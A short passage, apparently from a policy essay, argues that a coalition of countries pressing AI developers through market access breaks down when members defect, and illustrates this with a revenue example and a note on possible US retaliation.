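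The plan works only if enough countries stay in it. Suppose ten countries each provide 3% of a developer's revenue, and meeting their requirements costs the developer 10% of its revenue. The developer complies because leaving all ten markets would lose it 30%. If seven countries drop out, the remaining three provide only 9%, and the developer does better to leave those markets. Each country would be tempted to drop out, because it could get the newest model sooner while the others kept up the pressure. Countries that fear losing access to AI would be the most tempted.

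Even a united group would control only what developers sell to it, not what they use internally or release in the United States. The American government might also retaliate on behalf of its companies, as Trump threatened to do when the EU fined Google.
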